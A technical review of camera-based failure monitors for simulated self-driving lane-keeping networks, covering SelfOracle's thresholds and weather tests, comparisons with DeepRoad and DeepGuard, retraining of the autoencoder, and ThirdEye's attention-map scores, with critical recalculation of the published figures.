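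Varying the length of SelfOracle's running mean between 4 and 15 frames made little difference. However, the simulated weather and light in those tests changed gradually over 60-second cycles, so averaging over a second or so lost little, and a sudden hazard would be a harder test.

### False alarms per hour

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the driver would get 60 false alarms an hour on familiar roads if every alarm counts. This is because an hour contains 1,200 windows of three seconds, the approximate length that Stocco and colleagues use for scoring. A 1% rate would produce 12 false alarms an hour. This arithmetic treats ε as a share of windows, whereas SelfOracle's fit applies it to single frames.

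Stocco and colleagues ignore repeated alarms while a countermeasure is already under way. If alarms fall at random, a five-second pause after each one reduces the hourly count only from 60 to about 55. The count would fall further, to 15, if flagged windows clustered in runs of four and each run counted as one alarm.

Even that is probably too many false alarms for a system that hands control to a human driver. Rates of 0.001 and 0.0001 would mean about one false alarm an hour and one every eight hours. But Stocco and colleagues found that below ε = 0.01, SelfOracle missed most misbehaviours, which made it useless. The scores for normal and dangerous driving overlap, so lowering ε reduces false alarms only by missing more misbehaviours. Retraining the autoencoder on more kinds of normal driving might also reduce false alarms.

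The uncertainty-quantification study sets ε as low as 0.00001, which with one-second windows means one false alarm in almost 28 hours of nominal driving. But it estimates the threshold from only one nominal simulation per set of tests, so at that ε the threshold depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail.

### Calibrating on whole drives

Conformal prediction sets a threshold without assuming that the scores follow a Gamma distribution or any other particular one. Several recent robot monitors use it. In the simplest version, developers record n nominal runs that they did not use for training and note the highest score in each. They sort these n maxima from lowest to highest and set the threshold to the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the share of nominal runs in which they accept a false alarm.

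The guarantee requires the new run to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the runs is equally likely. The new run's maximum is then equally likely to take any rank, so it exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most ε. According to *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which uses the method for robot policies, the true probability falls short of ε by less than 1/(n + 1). Similarity between frames within a run doesn't affect the guarantee, because each run contributes only its maximum.

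With 19 sunny laps and ε = 0.05, the rank is 19, so the threshold is the highest score from any lap. A 5% guarantee needs at least 19 laps, and a 1% guarantee needs at least 99. SelfOracle's training data contain ten laps per track, so its developers would have had to drive more laps.

A 5% false-alarm rate per lap is much stricter than 5% per window. A training lap of the lake track took about a minute and a half, so the per-lap rate means about two laps with a false alarm an hour, compared with 60 flagged windows an hour at the per-window rate. The stricter rate requires a higher threshold, which probably lowers recall. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes using each run's maximum as simple but conservative.

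*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) set a threshold for each moment of a run, using the average nominal score at that moment and a margin around it. This suits a robot that repeats a task with a fixed beginning and end. On a closed track, the threshold could vary with the car's position instead of time, so a bridge that always scores high would get a higher threshold. On an unfamiliar road, there are no earlier nominal scores from which to compute such a threshold.

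*Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) uses conformal prediction to calculate upper bounds on how far a vehicle will stray sideways during a planned manoeuvre, and rules the manoeuvre out if the bound is too large for the lane. In its example, a car at 50 km/h must either change lanes or stop behind an obstacle. Because the bound concerns the car's position, it is closer to the definition of a misbehaviour than reconstruction error is, but it does not provide an alarm based on camera images.

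Conformal prediction addresses the shape of the curve and the similarity of neighbouring frames, but not changes in normal driving. A lap in drizzle is not exchangeable with 19 laps in sunshine, so the guarantee no longer holds in the conditions where SelfOracle raises extra false alarms. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which studies two-armed robots, warns of the same problem when surroundings change, hardware wears or sensors drift, and suggests recalibrating over time.

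Developers can also calibrate the alarm to limit missed failures. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) sets its threshold so that no more than a chosen share of the flights that become unsafe go without advance warning. This is arguably the more useful guarantee for a safety monitor, but it requires recordings of unsafe flights. A driving simulator could supply equivalent recordings of crashes, and the guarantee would then cover crashes from the same mix of tracks, weather and driving networks, but not kinds of failure that nobody had thought to simulate.

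## Tests of autoencoder monitors in simulated rain, snow, fog and darkness

Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle by letting three lane-keeping networks drive through simulated bad weather and recording every misbehaviour, meaning a crash or a departure from the road. With its variational autoencoder, SelfOracle predicted 405 of the 526 misbehaviours they scored, or 77%. It also raised 1,027 false alarms, a count that seems to leave out many repeats.

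### 72 drives in changing weather

DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur each drove the lake, jungle and mountain tracks in eight conditions, for a total of 72 two-lap simulations. One condition was sunshine, as in the training drives. Four others added a day/night cycle, rain, snow or fog, and the last three combined the day/night cycle with each kind of weather. The nine simulations in sunshine produced 122,432 images, and the 63 in changed conditions produced 656,160.

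Stocco and colleagues varied the weather during each drive by changing how many particles the simulator produced to create rain, snow and fog. Rain ranged from 100 to 10,000 particles a second, fog from 100 to 2,000 and snow from 100 to 800. Each effect cycled between its minimum and maximum over 60 seconds, and a simulated day also lasted 60 seconds. Because the cycles were so short, the car could pass the same place, such as the bridge on the lake track, in light and heavy weather and by day and night.

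Stocco and colleagues argue that gradual change makes a test more realistic. They contrast it with an earlier evaluation that trained a variational autoencoder on motorway scenes and used city streets as the unfamiliar images. A monitor can pass that test by telling two kinds of place apart. The road stays the same in the SelfOracle test, so the monitor has to detect how much conditions have worsened.

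Stocco and colleagues recorded 765 misbehaviours by the networks, or about 12 for every two-lap drive in changed conditions. Real cars crash far less often, so the same monitor would have much lower precision on a real road even if its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same.

### How the frames were labelled

The monitors scored all the recorded images afterwards, so no alarm slowed or stopped a car. In their earlier technical report, Stocco and colleagues explain that they did this to compare their method fairly with DeepRoad, the rival method.

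They labelled the frames by working backwards from each misbehaviour. If a car crashes at frame 1,000, the labels are as follows.

| Frames | Label | An alarm here counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 890–919, and earlier blocks of 30 | Normal window | False alarm |
| 920–949 | Detection window | Correct prediction |
| 950–999 | Reaction period | Nothing |
| 1,001–1,060 | Healing period | Nothing |

The paper calls the detection window an "anomalous window". The reaction period represents the time a driver or backup system would need to act. The healing period gives the car time to get back on the road, so that the frames just after a crash don't distort the scores.

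At 10 to 13 frames a second, a correct alarm comes roughly four to eight seconds before the crash. An alarm at frame 900 is too early and counts as false, even though the car crashes within ten seconds. An alarm at frame 960 is too late to count, so the crash is a miss if the monitor raised no alarm in the detection window.

A second crash is scored only if its detection window starts after the healing period of the first, which in the example means at frame 1,141 or later. This rule is probably why Stocco and colleagues scored only 526 of the 765 misbehaviours. The omitted crashes would have followed soon after another crash, often in the same bad weather, so they may have been easier than average to predict.

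### Recall and false alarms

The table gives the totals for all three driving networks. The areas, recall and precision come from the 63 drives in changed conditions, and the sunny false-alarm rates come from the other nine.

| Reconstructor | Area under precision-recall curve | Recall, ε = 0.05 | False alarms | Precision | Sunny false-alarm rate | Recall, ε = 0.01 | Sunny false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
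| Variational | 0.320 | 77% | 1,027 | 28% | 4.6% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Simple | 0.312 | 72% | 898 | 30% | 5.2% | 60% | 0.2% |
| Deep | 0.301 | 56% | 679 | 30% | 4.5% | 11% | 0.9% |
| Convolutional | 0.255 | 4% | 79 | 19% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 0.329 | 10% | 109 | 32% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

Nearly three in four of the variational autoencoder's alarms were false. The stricter setting, ε = 0.01, cut false alarms from 1,027 to 619 but also correct predictions from 405 to 294, so precision rose only from 28% to 32%.

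The simple autoencoder, with its single hidden layer, did about as well as the variational one. The deep autoencoder did worse, especially at the stricter setting, where its recall fell to 11%. Its threshold worked as intended in sunshine, giving a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, close to the 1% target. The recall was apparently low because its scores in dangerous weather were seldom much higher than its highest scores in sunshine. The variational autoencoder predicted five times as many misbehaviours at this setting, with fewer false alarms in sunshine.

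The introduction to Stocco and colleagues' technical report gives a false-alarm rate of 1% in nominal conditions alongside the 77% recall, but the report's table shows a rate of 4.6% at the setting that gave 77%. The published paper omits the claim.

The variational autoencoder's recall was similar across driving networks, at 76% of misbehaviours for both DAVE-2 and Epoch and 81% for Chauffeur. But its precision was 20% for Chauffeur, compared with 33% for DAVE-2 and 32% for Epoch, because Chauffeur failed less often and had about twice as many normal windows. The paper doesn't break down the results by weather or track, so we can't tell whether SelfOracle predicts failures in fog as well as it does in the dark, or whether most of the misses came from one difficult track.

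### Repeated false alarms

Stocco and colleagues don't count repeated false alarms while a countermeasure is under way. They don't report how many windows this removed, but readers can estimate the number from the table in their paper.

At ε = 0.01, the convolutional autoencoder never raised an alarm, so no windows were removed and its 16,242 normal windows should be the complete set. For the variational autoencoder at ε = 0.05, only 8,649 normal windows remain. If the missing 7,593 were all repeated false alarms, this monitor raised an alarm in 8,620 of the 16,242 normal windows, or 53%, whereas the published false-positive rate is 12%. The same calculation for ε = 0.01 gives 31%, compared with the published 5%.

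This makes SelfOracle's headline recall of 77% much less impressive, because random alarms in 53% of windows would predict about 53% of the misbehaviours. The stricter setting looks better in relative terms, with 56% recall compared with 31% for random alarms.

Whether it is fair to leave out repeated false alarms depends on the countermeasure. On average, each counted false alarm covers a run of about eight flagged windows, or roughly 20 to 25 seconds of the 60-second weather cycle. If a human driver takes over until the weather clears, counting one alarm per run is reasonable, although the driver would be in control about half the time. If the countermeasure lasts only for the two-window healing period, the alarm would sound again in every third window of a run, giving at least about 2,900 false alarms and a precision of at most about 12%.

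The published areas under the curve of recall against false-positive rate probably leave out the repeats too. Stocco and colleagues report an area of 0.924 for the variational autoencoder, but the area could not exceed 0.88 if the curve passed through 77% recall at a false-positive rate of 53%. The false-alarm rates in sunshine may also be affected, but the table lacks the counts needed to correct them.

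### Why the recurrent model predicted so little

The recurrent model had the largest area under the precision-recall curve, yet it predicted only 10% of misbehaviours at ε = 0.05. This is possible because the area depends only on the order of the scores. If all the windows before a crash scored 0.7 and all the normal ones scored 0.5, the area would be 1, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would never raise an alarm.

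The recurrent model's threshold was clearly too high. The Gamma fit was supposed to let about 5% of nominal scores exceed it, but in the sunny drives the false-alarm rate was zero for two driving networks and 0.1% for Epoch. Stocco and colleagues present these near-zero rates as a good result and as support for the Gamma distribution. For this model, I think they are evidence against it, since the fit missed its target by almost five percentage points. The paper doesn't explain why, but one possibility is that a few very large errors in the training data stretched the fitted curve.

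A lower threshold would have raised the recall, perhaps to about the level of the variational autoencoder, since the areas are so similar. But that threshold might not have kept false alarms in sunshine at 5%. Setting the threshold again from separate sunny drives and repeating the scoring would have been a sensible check.

The recurrent model's lead was also very small, with an area of 0.329 against 0.320, and it was scored on 513 misbehaviours instead of 526. It had the largest area only for DAVE-2; the deep autoencoder had the largest for Epoch, and the variational one for Chauffeur. Stocco and colleagues warn that models with similar areas can differ greatly in recall. For DAVE-2, the simple autoencoder's area was only 0.006 larger than the deep one's, but its recall at ε = 0.05 was 17 percentage points higher.

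According to the paper, the recurrent model raised no false alarms in 23,728 normal, sunny windows. But the 122,432 sunny images would fill only about 4,080 non-overlapping windows of 30 frames, so the evidence for a false alarm rate of zero may be weaker than it seems.

### "Up to six seconds in advance"

Stocco and colleagues state in the paper's abstract that SelfOracle can predict 77% of misbehaviours "up to six seconds in advance", but the two figures come from different measurements. They measured the 77% with a reaction period of 50 frames, which is four to five seconds. To study longer warnings, they varied the reaction period up to 60 frames and recalculated the area under the precision-recall curve, not the recall. Sixty frames last six seconds at 10 frames a second, but 4.6 seconds at 13.

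They expected earlier predictions to be much harder, but the area fell only slightly. They attribute this to the fairly high level of unfamiliar weather throughout the drives. They warn that the result "must be taken with care" because the tracks were designed to have weather that intensified smoothly.

This warning deserves more weight than the claim. If rain takes 30 seconds to build up and 30 seconds to ease off, its intensity changes by only a fifth of the full range in six seconds. The images six seconds before a crash therefore look much like those at the crash, and a score that rises with the rain will be high at both times, even though the car may still be driving well at the earlier one.

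A rain gauge that sounds an alarm above a fixed intensity might give as much warning as SelfOracle. Stocco and colleagues did not test such a baseline, although the simulator controls the particle rate and could have supplied the readings. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much SelfOracle adds to the knowledge that networks trained in sunshine tend to crash in heavy weather. Stocco and colleagues later claimed a shorter warning for ThirdEye, of up to three seconds.

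### The comparison with DeepRoad

The tests compared SelfOracle with a baseline from *DeepRoad*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues. *DeepRoad* mainly generated artificial snowy and rainy images to find faults in steering networks, but it also proposed the method used as the baseline, which checks each camera image before the network uses it.

The check uses VGGNet, a network trained to recognise objects in ordinary photographs, to convert an image into a long list of visual features. Zhang and colleagues add a measure of which features tend to occur together, which captures texture. Principal component analysis then reduces all this to three numbers per image. The check averages the distances between these numbers and those of the 100 nearest stored training images. If the average is too large, the system rejects the image.

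Zhang and colleagues tried this on real footage, with sunny images from Udacity and heavy snow and rain from YouTube. With a threshold of 2.5, the check would reject all the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. The experiment did not involve crashes, and they picked 2.5 as an illustration after plotting the distances. They also calculated the principal components from the training images and a batch of new images together. A batch of snowy images helps create a component that separates snow from sunshine, but a monitor judging a single frame doesn't have this help.

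Stocco and colleagues could not obtain DeepRoad's code, so they wrote their own version from the description. Their version stored 3,000 training images instead of 600 and averaged the 500 smallest distances. They used this average instead of the reconstruction error and fitted the threshold in the same way.

This version predicted 172 of the 526 misbehaviours (33%) at ε = 0.05, with 1,246 false alarms and a precision of 12%. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.159, half that of the variational autoencoder. Its threshold was also unreliable at the stricter setting, producing a false-alarm rate of 4% in sunshine instead of 1%.

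With the repeats put back, the false-positive rates at ε = 0.05 are about 28% for DeepRoad and 53% for the variational autoencoder, compared with the published 10% and 12%. SelfOracle's higher recall therefore comes partly from raising far more alarms. A fairer comparison uses the variational autoencoder at ε = 0.01, where it flags about 31% of normal windows and has a recall of 56%, still well above DeepRoad's 33%.

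SelfOracle was therefore the better predictor in this test, though DeepRoad is a weak baseline. DeepRoad was built to recognise unfamiliar weather, and its developers did not tune or check the version used here. It was also slower, taking about 45 milliseconds per prediction compared with SelfOracle's 3, but was still fast enough to keep up with the camera.

### DeepGuard

*DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) uses the same reconstruction error, kind of Gamma threshold and modified Udacity simulator as SelfOracle, but adds automatic responses to the alarms. Hussain and colleagues collected new data on the three tracks, with 120,624 images for training and 650,866 for evaluation, and retrained DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur. They tested a variational autoencoder, a deep autoencoder and a denoising autoencoder, which normally learns to rebuild a clean image from a deliberately corrupted one.

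The variational autoencoder again did best. At ε = 0.05, Hussain and colleagues report recall of 93% for Chauffeur, 83% for DAVE-2 and 80% for Epoch. They compare DeepGuard's 93%, from the network where it did best, with SelfOracle's 77%, which covers all three networks together. The table compares the two systems' variational autoencoders on each network.

| | DAVE-2 | Epoch | Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|---|
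| SelfOracle: misbehaviours predicted | 149 of 196 (76.0%) | 158 of 209 (75.6%) | 98 of 121 (81.0%) |
| DeepGuard: misbehaviours predicted | 184 of 220 (83.6%) | 207 of 259 (79.9%) | 120 of 128 (93.8%) |
| SelfOracle: false alarms | 304 | 331 | 392 |
| DeepGuard: false alarms | 309 | 316 | 338 |
| SelfOracle: precision | 33% | 32% | 20% |
| DeepGuard: precision | 37% | 40% | 26% |
| SelfOracle: area under precision-recall curve | 0.354 | 0.391 | 0.242 |
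| DeepGuard: area under precision-recall curve | 0.356 | 0.425 | 0.245 |

Across all three networks, DeepGuard predicted 511 of 607 misbehaviours, or 84%, compared with 77% for SelfOracle. However, the monitors were tested on different drives, because Hussain and colleagues took SelfOracle's numbers from the 2020 paper and tested DeepGuard on their own recordings. The two monitors have almost identical areas under the curve on DAVE-2 and Chauffeur, so their scores seem to separate dangerous windows from normal ones about equally well. Since both use the same kind of autoencoder, differences in the drives or in where the threshold was set could explain much of DeepGuard's gain.

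DeepGuard's false alarms are harder to assess. Hussain and colleagues ran sunny simulations to measure the false-alarm rate but do not publish the result. They define a false positive as a warning in normal conditions, such as sunshine, but later say they measured the rate on tracks with added weather. The number of normal windows also changes from one autoencoder to the next, much as it does for SelfOracle, so Hussain and colleagues may also have left out repeated alarms. If they did, the true share of flagged windows would be higher than the published 10% to 15%.

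Hussain and colleagues write that a threshold for ε = 0.01 made the monitor useless, because recall and the false-positive rate both fell to about zero. This conflicts with SelfOracle's results, in which the variational autoencoder still predicted 56% of misbehaviours at that setting. The two methods are very similar, so the difference shows how sensitive the results are to details of training and fitting that neither paper examines.

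### DeepGuard's responses to an alarm

DeepGuard chooses its response by the size of the reconstruction error:

- From 0.05 to 0.059, it first does nothing, in case the disturbance passes. Above 0.055, it gives the driver a lane-departure warning.
- From 0.059 to 0.069, it also reduces the car's speed.
- From 0.069, it applies the emergency brake and then hands control to the driver.

Hussain and colleagues chose these limits because most collisions in the simulator happened when the error was above 0.069. The paper gives the same limits for all three autoencoders, although different autoencoders generally produce errors of different sizes. The limits are also close together. If DeepGuard's nominal errors followed the Gamma curve in SelfOracle's published example, the range from doing nothing to emergency braking would span about two standard deviations, and about one sunny frame in 220 would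 exceed 0.069 and trigger emergency braking. Averaging over several frames would prevent some of these stops, but emergency braking on a clear road is dangerous in traffic.

Another weakness of the lane-departure warning is that Hussain and colleagues assume a rising error means the car has left the centre of its lane, even though the error does not directly measure the car's position.

According to the paper, the responses prevented between 86% and 91% of the predicted misbehaviours, depending on the network and autoencoder. With the variational autoencoder, they prevented 91% for Chauffeur, 89% for Epoch and 88% for DAVE-2. If these percentages apply to the predictions in the table, DeepGuard would have prevented about 85%, 71% and 74% of all misbehaviours on the three networks, respectively.

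This result would be more useful than recall because it concerns what happens to the car. The description implies a closed-loop test, in which the alarms changed the driving. But Hussain and colleagues don't report the number of runs or prevented crashes, and they don't describe the procedure. They also don't say whether a person was at the controls to answer the warnings, or how often each response was used.

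It is also unclear how they identified a prevented crash. Once the car has braked, nobody can observe whether it would have left the road. One could run each drive twice from the same starting point, with the responses on and off, and compare the crashes, but the paper reports no such control runs. Without them, a car that stops at every alarm could appear to prevent nearly every predicted crash, including those that would not have happened anyway.

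Hussain and colleagues argue that DeepGuard is safer than SelfOracle because SelfOracle's healing starts only after a misbehaviour. They seem to have misread the frame labels. Stocco and colleagues leave the healing period, which follows a crash, out of the scores. In their design, an alarm triggers the countermeasure before the crash, and the reaction period is the time reserved for that countermeasure. SelfOracle's countermeasures were never tested, so the two papers can't be used to compare how many crashes each system would prevent.

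## Retraining the autoencoder when normal driving changes

If the autoencoder is never retrained, the monitor will raise a false alarm every time the car drives through the same kind of harmless drizzle. Retraining the autoencoder on images from those drives should stop these alarms. The images are of little direct use for retraining the driving network, because nobody has recorded the right steering angle for them.

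In a short 2020 workshop paper, *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, Stocco and Tonella first proposed retraining SelfOracle's autoencoder when normal driving changes. A year later, in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, they changed the retraining method and tested it on three tracks instead of one.

Choosing the images for retraining is difficult. The autoencoder should learn to reconstruct scenes that were merely rare in the training data and new conditions that the car can handle, but it should still reconstruct dangerous conditions poorly. All three can produce high reconstruction errors, so the framework also measures how well the car is driving.

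### Selecting the images

For every frame, the framework records the camera image, its reconstruction error and a measure of confidence in the driving. Stocco and Tonella tried two confidence measures.

One measure is the driving network's uncertainty. The network processes each image 128 times with different random parts switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The average output becomes the steering angle, and the variance measures the uncertainty. Stocco and Tonella set the limit at the 95th percentile of a curve fitted to the uncertainty values, much as they set the alarm threshold. The published limit for the lake track, 1.04 × 10⁻¹⁵, is probably a misprint, because the limit for the jungle track is 0.0104.

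The other measure is the car's distance from the centre of the road. The limit is 1.5 metres on the lake and mountain tracks and 0.5 metres on the narrower jungle track. The distance is easy to measure in a simulator, but a real car would need good lane detection or precise positioning.

The framework then sorts the frames as follows.

| | Confidence measure within its limit | Confidence measure over its limit |
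|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error above θ | Likely false alarm | Likely correct alarm |
| Reconstruction error below θ | Likely normal driving | Likely missed alarm |

Only the likely false alarms guide the retraining. The framework puts images that coincide with poor driving in a separate store for later evaluation.

### Weighting the images and resetting the threshold

A few dozen new images would have little influence among thousands of old ones. In the workshop paper, Stocco and Tonella therefore copied the likely false alarms several times. The 2021 version of this method, called rebalancing, also discards some of the images that the autoencoder already rebuilds well. In one example, it cuts the well-rebuilt images from 2,314 to 1,157 and increases the likely false alarms from 26 to 52.

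Stocco and Tonella argue that rebalancing makes the training set grow quickly when there are many false alarms. Their example doesn't show this, because they add 1,400 and 1,000 images and get 3,100. The correct total is 2,400, which is smaller than the 2,700 images they started with.

Their newer method gives each image a weight instead. Retraining minimises

L = Σ wᵢ × d(xᵢ, xᵢ′)

where d is the reconstruction error and the weight wᵢ is based on the error that the autoencoder makes on image i. Suppose one image has an error of 100 and another an error of 400. In ordinary training, the second contributes four times as much to the total. If the weights equal the errors before retraining, it contributes 16 times as much at the start, so training concentrates on the images that the autoencoder rebuilds worst.

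Stocco and Tonella write that weighting requires no additional images, but their framework adds newly collected images to the training set. They presumably mean that weighting requires no duplicate images, since an autoencoder would be unlikely to learn to reconstruct drizzle without training on images of it.

After retraining, the framework recalculates the threshold from the new reconstruction errors and replaces the old monitor. It could retrain whenever the store of new images is full or after a fixed time. A small store allows faster adaptation but requires more frequent retraining, and Stocco and Tonella did not test how to balance the two.

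If developers reset the threshold but keep the target false-alarm rate ε at 0.05, about 5% of nominal scores will again exceed the new threshold, however well the autoencoder now rebuilds the images. Retraining would then help only if the new threshold were lower and caught more failures. To get fewer false alarms, developers would have to choose a smaller ε or keep the old threshold. Stocco and Tonella kept the old threshold in their experiments, so their results don't describe the complete procedure.

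### False alarms before and after

Of the two experiments, only the workshop one retrained the monitor for a change in the weather. DAVE-2 drove the lake track at 15 mph in light rain of 100 to 1,000 particles a second, at most a tenth of the heaviest rain in the SelfOracle tests. The monitor wrongly flagged 143 frames (13.48%). After retraining, it flagged 13 frames (1.05%) in a new drive. In a separate test in sunshine, the number of flagged frames fell from 65 (5.12%) to one (0.09%).

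The 2021 experiment covered all three tracks at 30 mph. Each track had its own DAVE-2 and variational autoencoders. Stocco and Tonella trained the autoencoders on one sunny lap, using only the centre camera and no artificially altered images. They varied the code length from 2 to 16 numbers and used two training losses, plain squared error and the usual variational loss. They then recorded a sunny drive, retrained each autoencoder and counted the false alarms in further sunny drives.

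The table shows averages over the three tracks for a two-number code, the length used in SelfOracle, and for the 16-number code that Stocco and Tonella recommend. The two-number version uses squared error, and the 16-number version uses the variational loss. Recall comes from a separate test in rain.

| Code length | Confidence measure | Retraining | Frames wrongly flagged in sunshine | Recall in rain |
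|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | None | 156 | 66% |
| 2 | Uncertainty | Rebalancing | 82 | 59% |
| 2 | Uncertainty | Weighting | 63 | 67% |
| 2 | Distance | Rebalancing | 67 | 67% |
| 2 | Distance | Weighting | 60 | 72% |
| 16 | None | None | 149 | 73% |
| 16 | Uncertainty | Rebalancing | 14 | 90% |
| 16 | Uncertainty | Weighting | 11 | 91% |
| 16 | Distance | Rebalancing | 9 | 90% |
| 16 | Distance | Weighting | 3 | 91% |

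The paper reports false positives for this test as counts. If a drive had 2,340 frames, as in one of the paper's examples, the false-positive rate fell from about 6% to 0.1% in the best result. The length of the autoencoder's code mattered more than the retraining method, probably because a code of only two numbers can represent little about new scenes.

Retraining can also damage what a network has already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Stocco and Tonella measured it as the average change in reconstruction error on frames that had scored below the threshold. For the autoencoder with a 16-number code, trained with squared error, the change was 39 to 41 with weighting and 44 to 48 with rebalancing, compared with thresholds of 253 to 326. The measure ignores whether the error rose or fell, so a frame that the autoencoder now reconstructs better also counts as forgetting.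 The low rate of false alarms in sunny conditions is better evidence that little was lost.

These sunny drives contain no new weather, so they mainly show that an autoencoder can learn more about roads it was already trained on. Simply training on more laps or for longer might have worked just as well. Stocco and Tonella had ten recorded laps per track and used one for the autoencoders. They did not compare their method with training on the other nine, or with 50 more rounds of ordinary training, the same number the retraining used.

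The experiment also doesn't show that the confidence test is useful. Both measures correctly recognised more than 90% of the sunny false alarms, but the uncertainty limit should let through about 95% of all sunny frames, whether or not the monitor flags them. Stocco and Tonella don't report how many frames from the seconds before a crash the test would keep out, which is more important.

### Did the monitor still predict failures?

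To measure recall, Stocco and Tonella used drives in which the rain became as heavy as in the SelfOracle tests and caused misbehaviours. They counted an alarm as correct if it came within a three-second window before a misbehaviour. Recall rose in most configurations, including from 73% to about 90% for the 16-number code in the table. Predictions were about equally good one to three seconds ahead and got worse beyond four seconds.

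An increase in recall is surprising when the threshold stays the same, because some rainy images must score higher than before even though retraining aims to lower reconstruction errors. The retrained autoencoders may have become so specialised in sunny images that they reconstructed rainy ones less well, but Stocco and Tonella don't discuss the reason.

The original and retrained monitors may not have been tested on the same failures. On the jungle track, every recall figure for a retrained monitor is a multiple of 4%, which is consistent with 25 failures. The figures for the original monitors include 27%, 59% and 77%, which are impossible with 25. If there were only 25 failures, detecting or missing one would change recall by four percentage points.

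The areas under the curves don't answer the question because they seem to come from the alarms at a single threshold, although they should be independent of the threshold. Whenever a retrained monitor has a precision of 100%, its area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate is exactly halfway between its recall and 1. For example, the area is 0.64 when recall is 28% and 0.92 when recall is 84%.

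The precision figures reach about 90%, compared with SelfOracle's original 28%, but they leave out alarms in harmless light rain, which retraining is meant to prevent. Stocco and Tonella counted false alarms only on sunny drives and correct predictions only on rainy ones.

### Learning danger as normal

The worst outcome of retraining would be that the autoencoder learns to reconstruct the images leading up to a crash. Those images would then get low anomaly scores, and the monitor would give no warning before the next crash of the same kind. Stocco and Tonella acknowledge that the monitor may become less sensitive if the car drives acceptably on images that should count as anomalies and the autoencoder learns to reconstruct them.

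Their main protection is the confidence test. If the car repeatedly crashes or leaves the road, they would also take it out of service and retrain the driving network offline. They also recommend keeping an archive of older images so that the autoencoder doesn't fit only the latest conditions, but they did not test an archive.

The confidence test is weakest in the seconds when an alarm would be most useful. A car travelling at 30 mph and pointing 2.5° away from the road's direction moves sideways at about 0.6 metres a second, so it takes about two and a half seconds to get from the centre to the 1.5-metre limit. Until then, the framework treats any alarm as a likely false one and uses the image to retrain the autoencoder.

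Uncertainty has a similar weakness, because a driving network can be confident when it is wrong. Stocco and Tonella found that uncertainty did not immediately reflect a sudden hazard on the jungle track. Weighting could then make the mistake worse, because images in heavy rain tend to have high reconstruction errors, so any that pass the confidence test get some of the largest weights.

One could hold each image back for about ten seconds and discard it if a misbehaviour follows. Neither paper describes such a delay. It would help with crashes, but not with near misses or cases where a human driver takes over in time.

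The danger could also build up over several rounds of retraining. If each round adds slightly heavier rain, the monitor may eventually accept rain in which the driving network fails. Both experiments retrained the monitor only once before testing it.

Stocco and Tonella write that the problem did not arise in their experiments, since the monitor detected most failures both before and after retraining. But the 2021 experiment could hardly have revealed it, because the retraining images came from sunny drives by networks that could complete several laps without a misbehaviour. The autoencoder therefore had no images leading up to a failure to learn from.

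The light-rain drive in the workshop paper is more relevant, because two misbehaviours occurred in those conditions. The monitor detected both of them before and after retraining. Two detections are very little evidence, since a monitor that catches half of all failures would catch both a quarter of the time. A proper test would retrain the autoencoder on drives with many misbehaviours in moderate rain, with and without the confidence test, and measure recall on new misbehaviours in the same rain.

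### Later approaches

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a more recent way to collect new data. When a monitor detects unfamiliar input, it switches to a fallback without AI and records the sensor data for later improvement. Developers can then examine the data before any model is trained on it.

Weiß, Hosahalli Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, leave the decision to retrain to a human operator. Their system reports a change in the data only when three statistical tests agree. After a real software update, its F1 score fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Retraining raised it to 0.65 on the new data and left it at 0.69 on the old. The system monitors software services in connected vehicles, so these results are weak evidence for how retraining would work with camera images, but the test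 included a real change in normal conditions, which the 2021 experiment lacked.

The closest successor is *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026), which also improves a driving monitor in repeated rounds and was tested on Baidu's Apollo driving system in the CARLA simulator. It searches for simulated situations in which the current monitor makes mistakes, runs them and adds the results to the training data. It labels a frame as dangerous if a collision follows within a set number of seconds, so an image from just before a recorded crash can't enter the training data as normal.

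With the same simulation budget, this search beat both uniform sampling and a search for collisions, by up to 13.2 F1 points on dangerous situations that the monitor had missed. However, EvoEye uses signals from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules, which a single lane-keeping network does not have. It also needs examples of crashes and learns only from the kinds of situations its developers choose to simulate.

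## Scoring the network's attention maps

ThirdEye computes its score from the driving network's attention map rather than the camera image. Two networks generally produce different maps from the same image, so the score could in principle reveal a faulty network that SelfOracle would miss.

### From a steering angle to a map

The driving network is a function f that turns an image x into an angle between −25° (full left) and +25° (full right). Stocco and colleagues define the attention map as the derivative

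h(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x

The map has one value for every pixel and colour channel. Each value is how much the steering angle would change, per unit of brightness, if that pixel became slightly brighter in that channel and nothing else in the image changed.

Suppose a network uses only two pixels, one on each edge of the lane, and steers by f = 20 × (left − right). Its map is +20 at the left pixel, −20 at the right pixel and 0 everywhere else. This network is linear, so its map is the same for every image and a monitor can't use it to judge the current situation. Real driving networks have non-linear functions between their layers, so their maps vary between images.

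Some faults don't show up in the derivative. If a faulty network adds 5° to every angle, its map is identical to the healthy network's on every image, because the derivative of a constant is zero. The car pulls to the right, and the monitor can react only after the car's new position has changed the images. If a faulty network halves every angle, it produces the healthy network's map at half strength.

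### Averaging over noisy copies

The derivative of a deep network can differ sharply between two nearly identical images, which makes the raw map grainy. ThirdEye therefore uses a method that Smilkov and colleagues introduced in *SmoothGrad* (2017). It makes several copies of the image, adds random noise to each, computes a map for every copy and averages the maps:

ĥ(x) = (1/n) × Σ h(x + εᵢ), with εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²)

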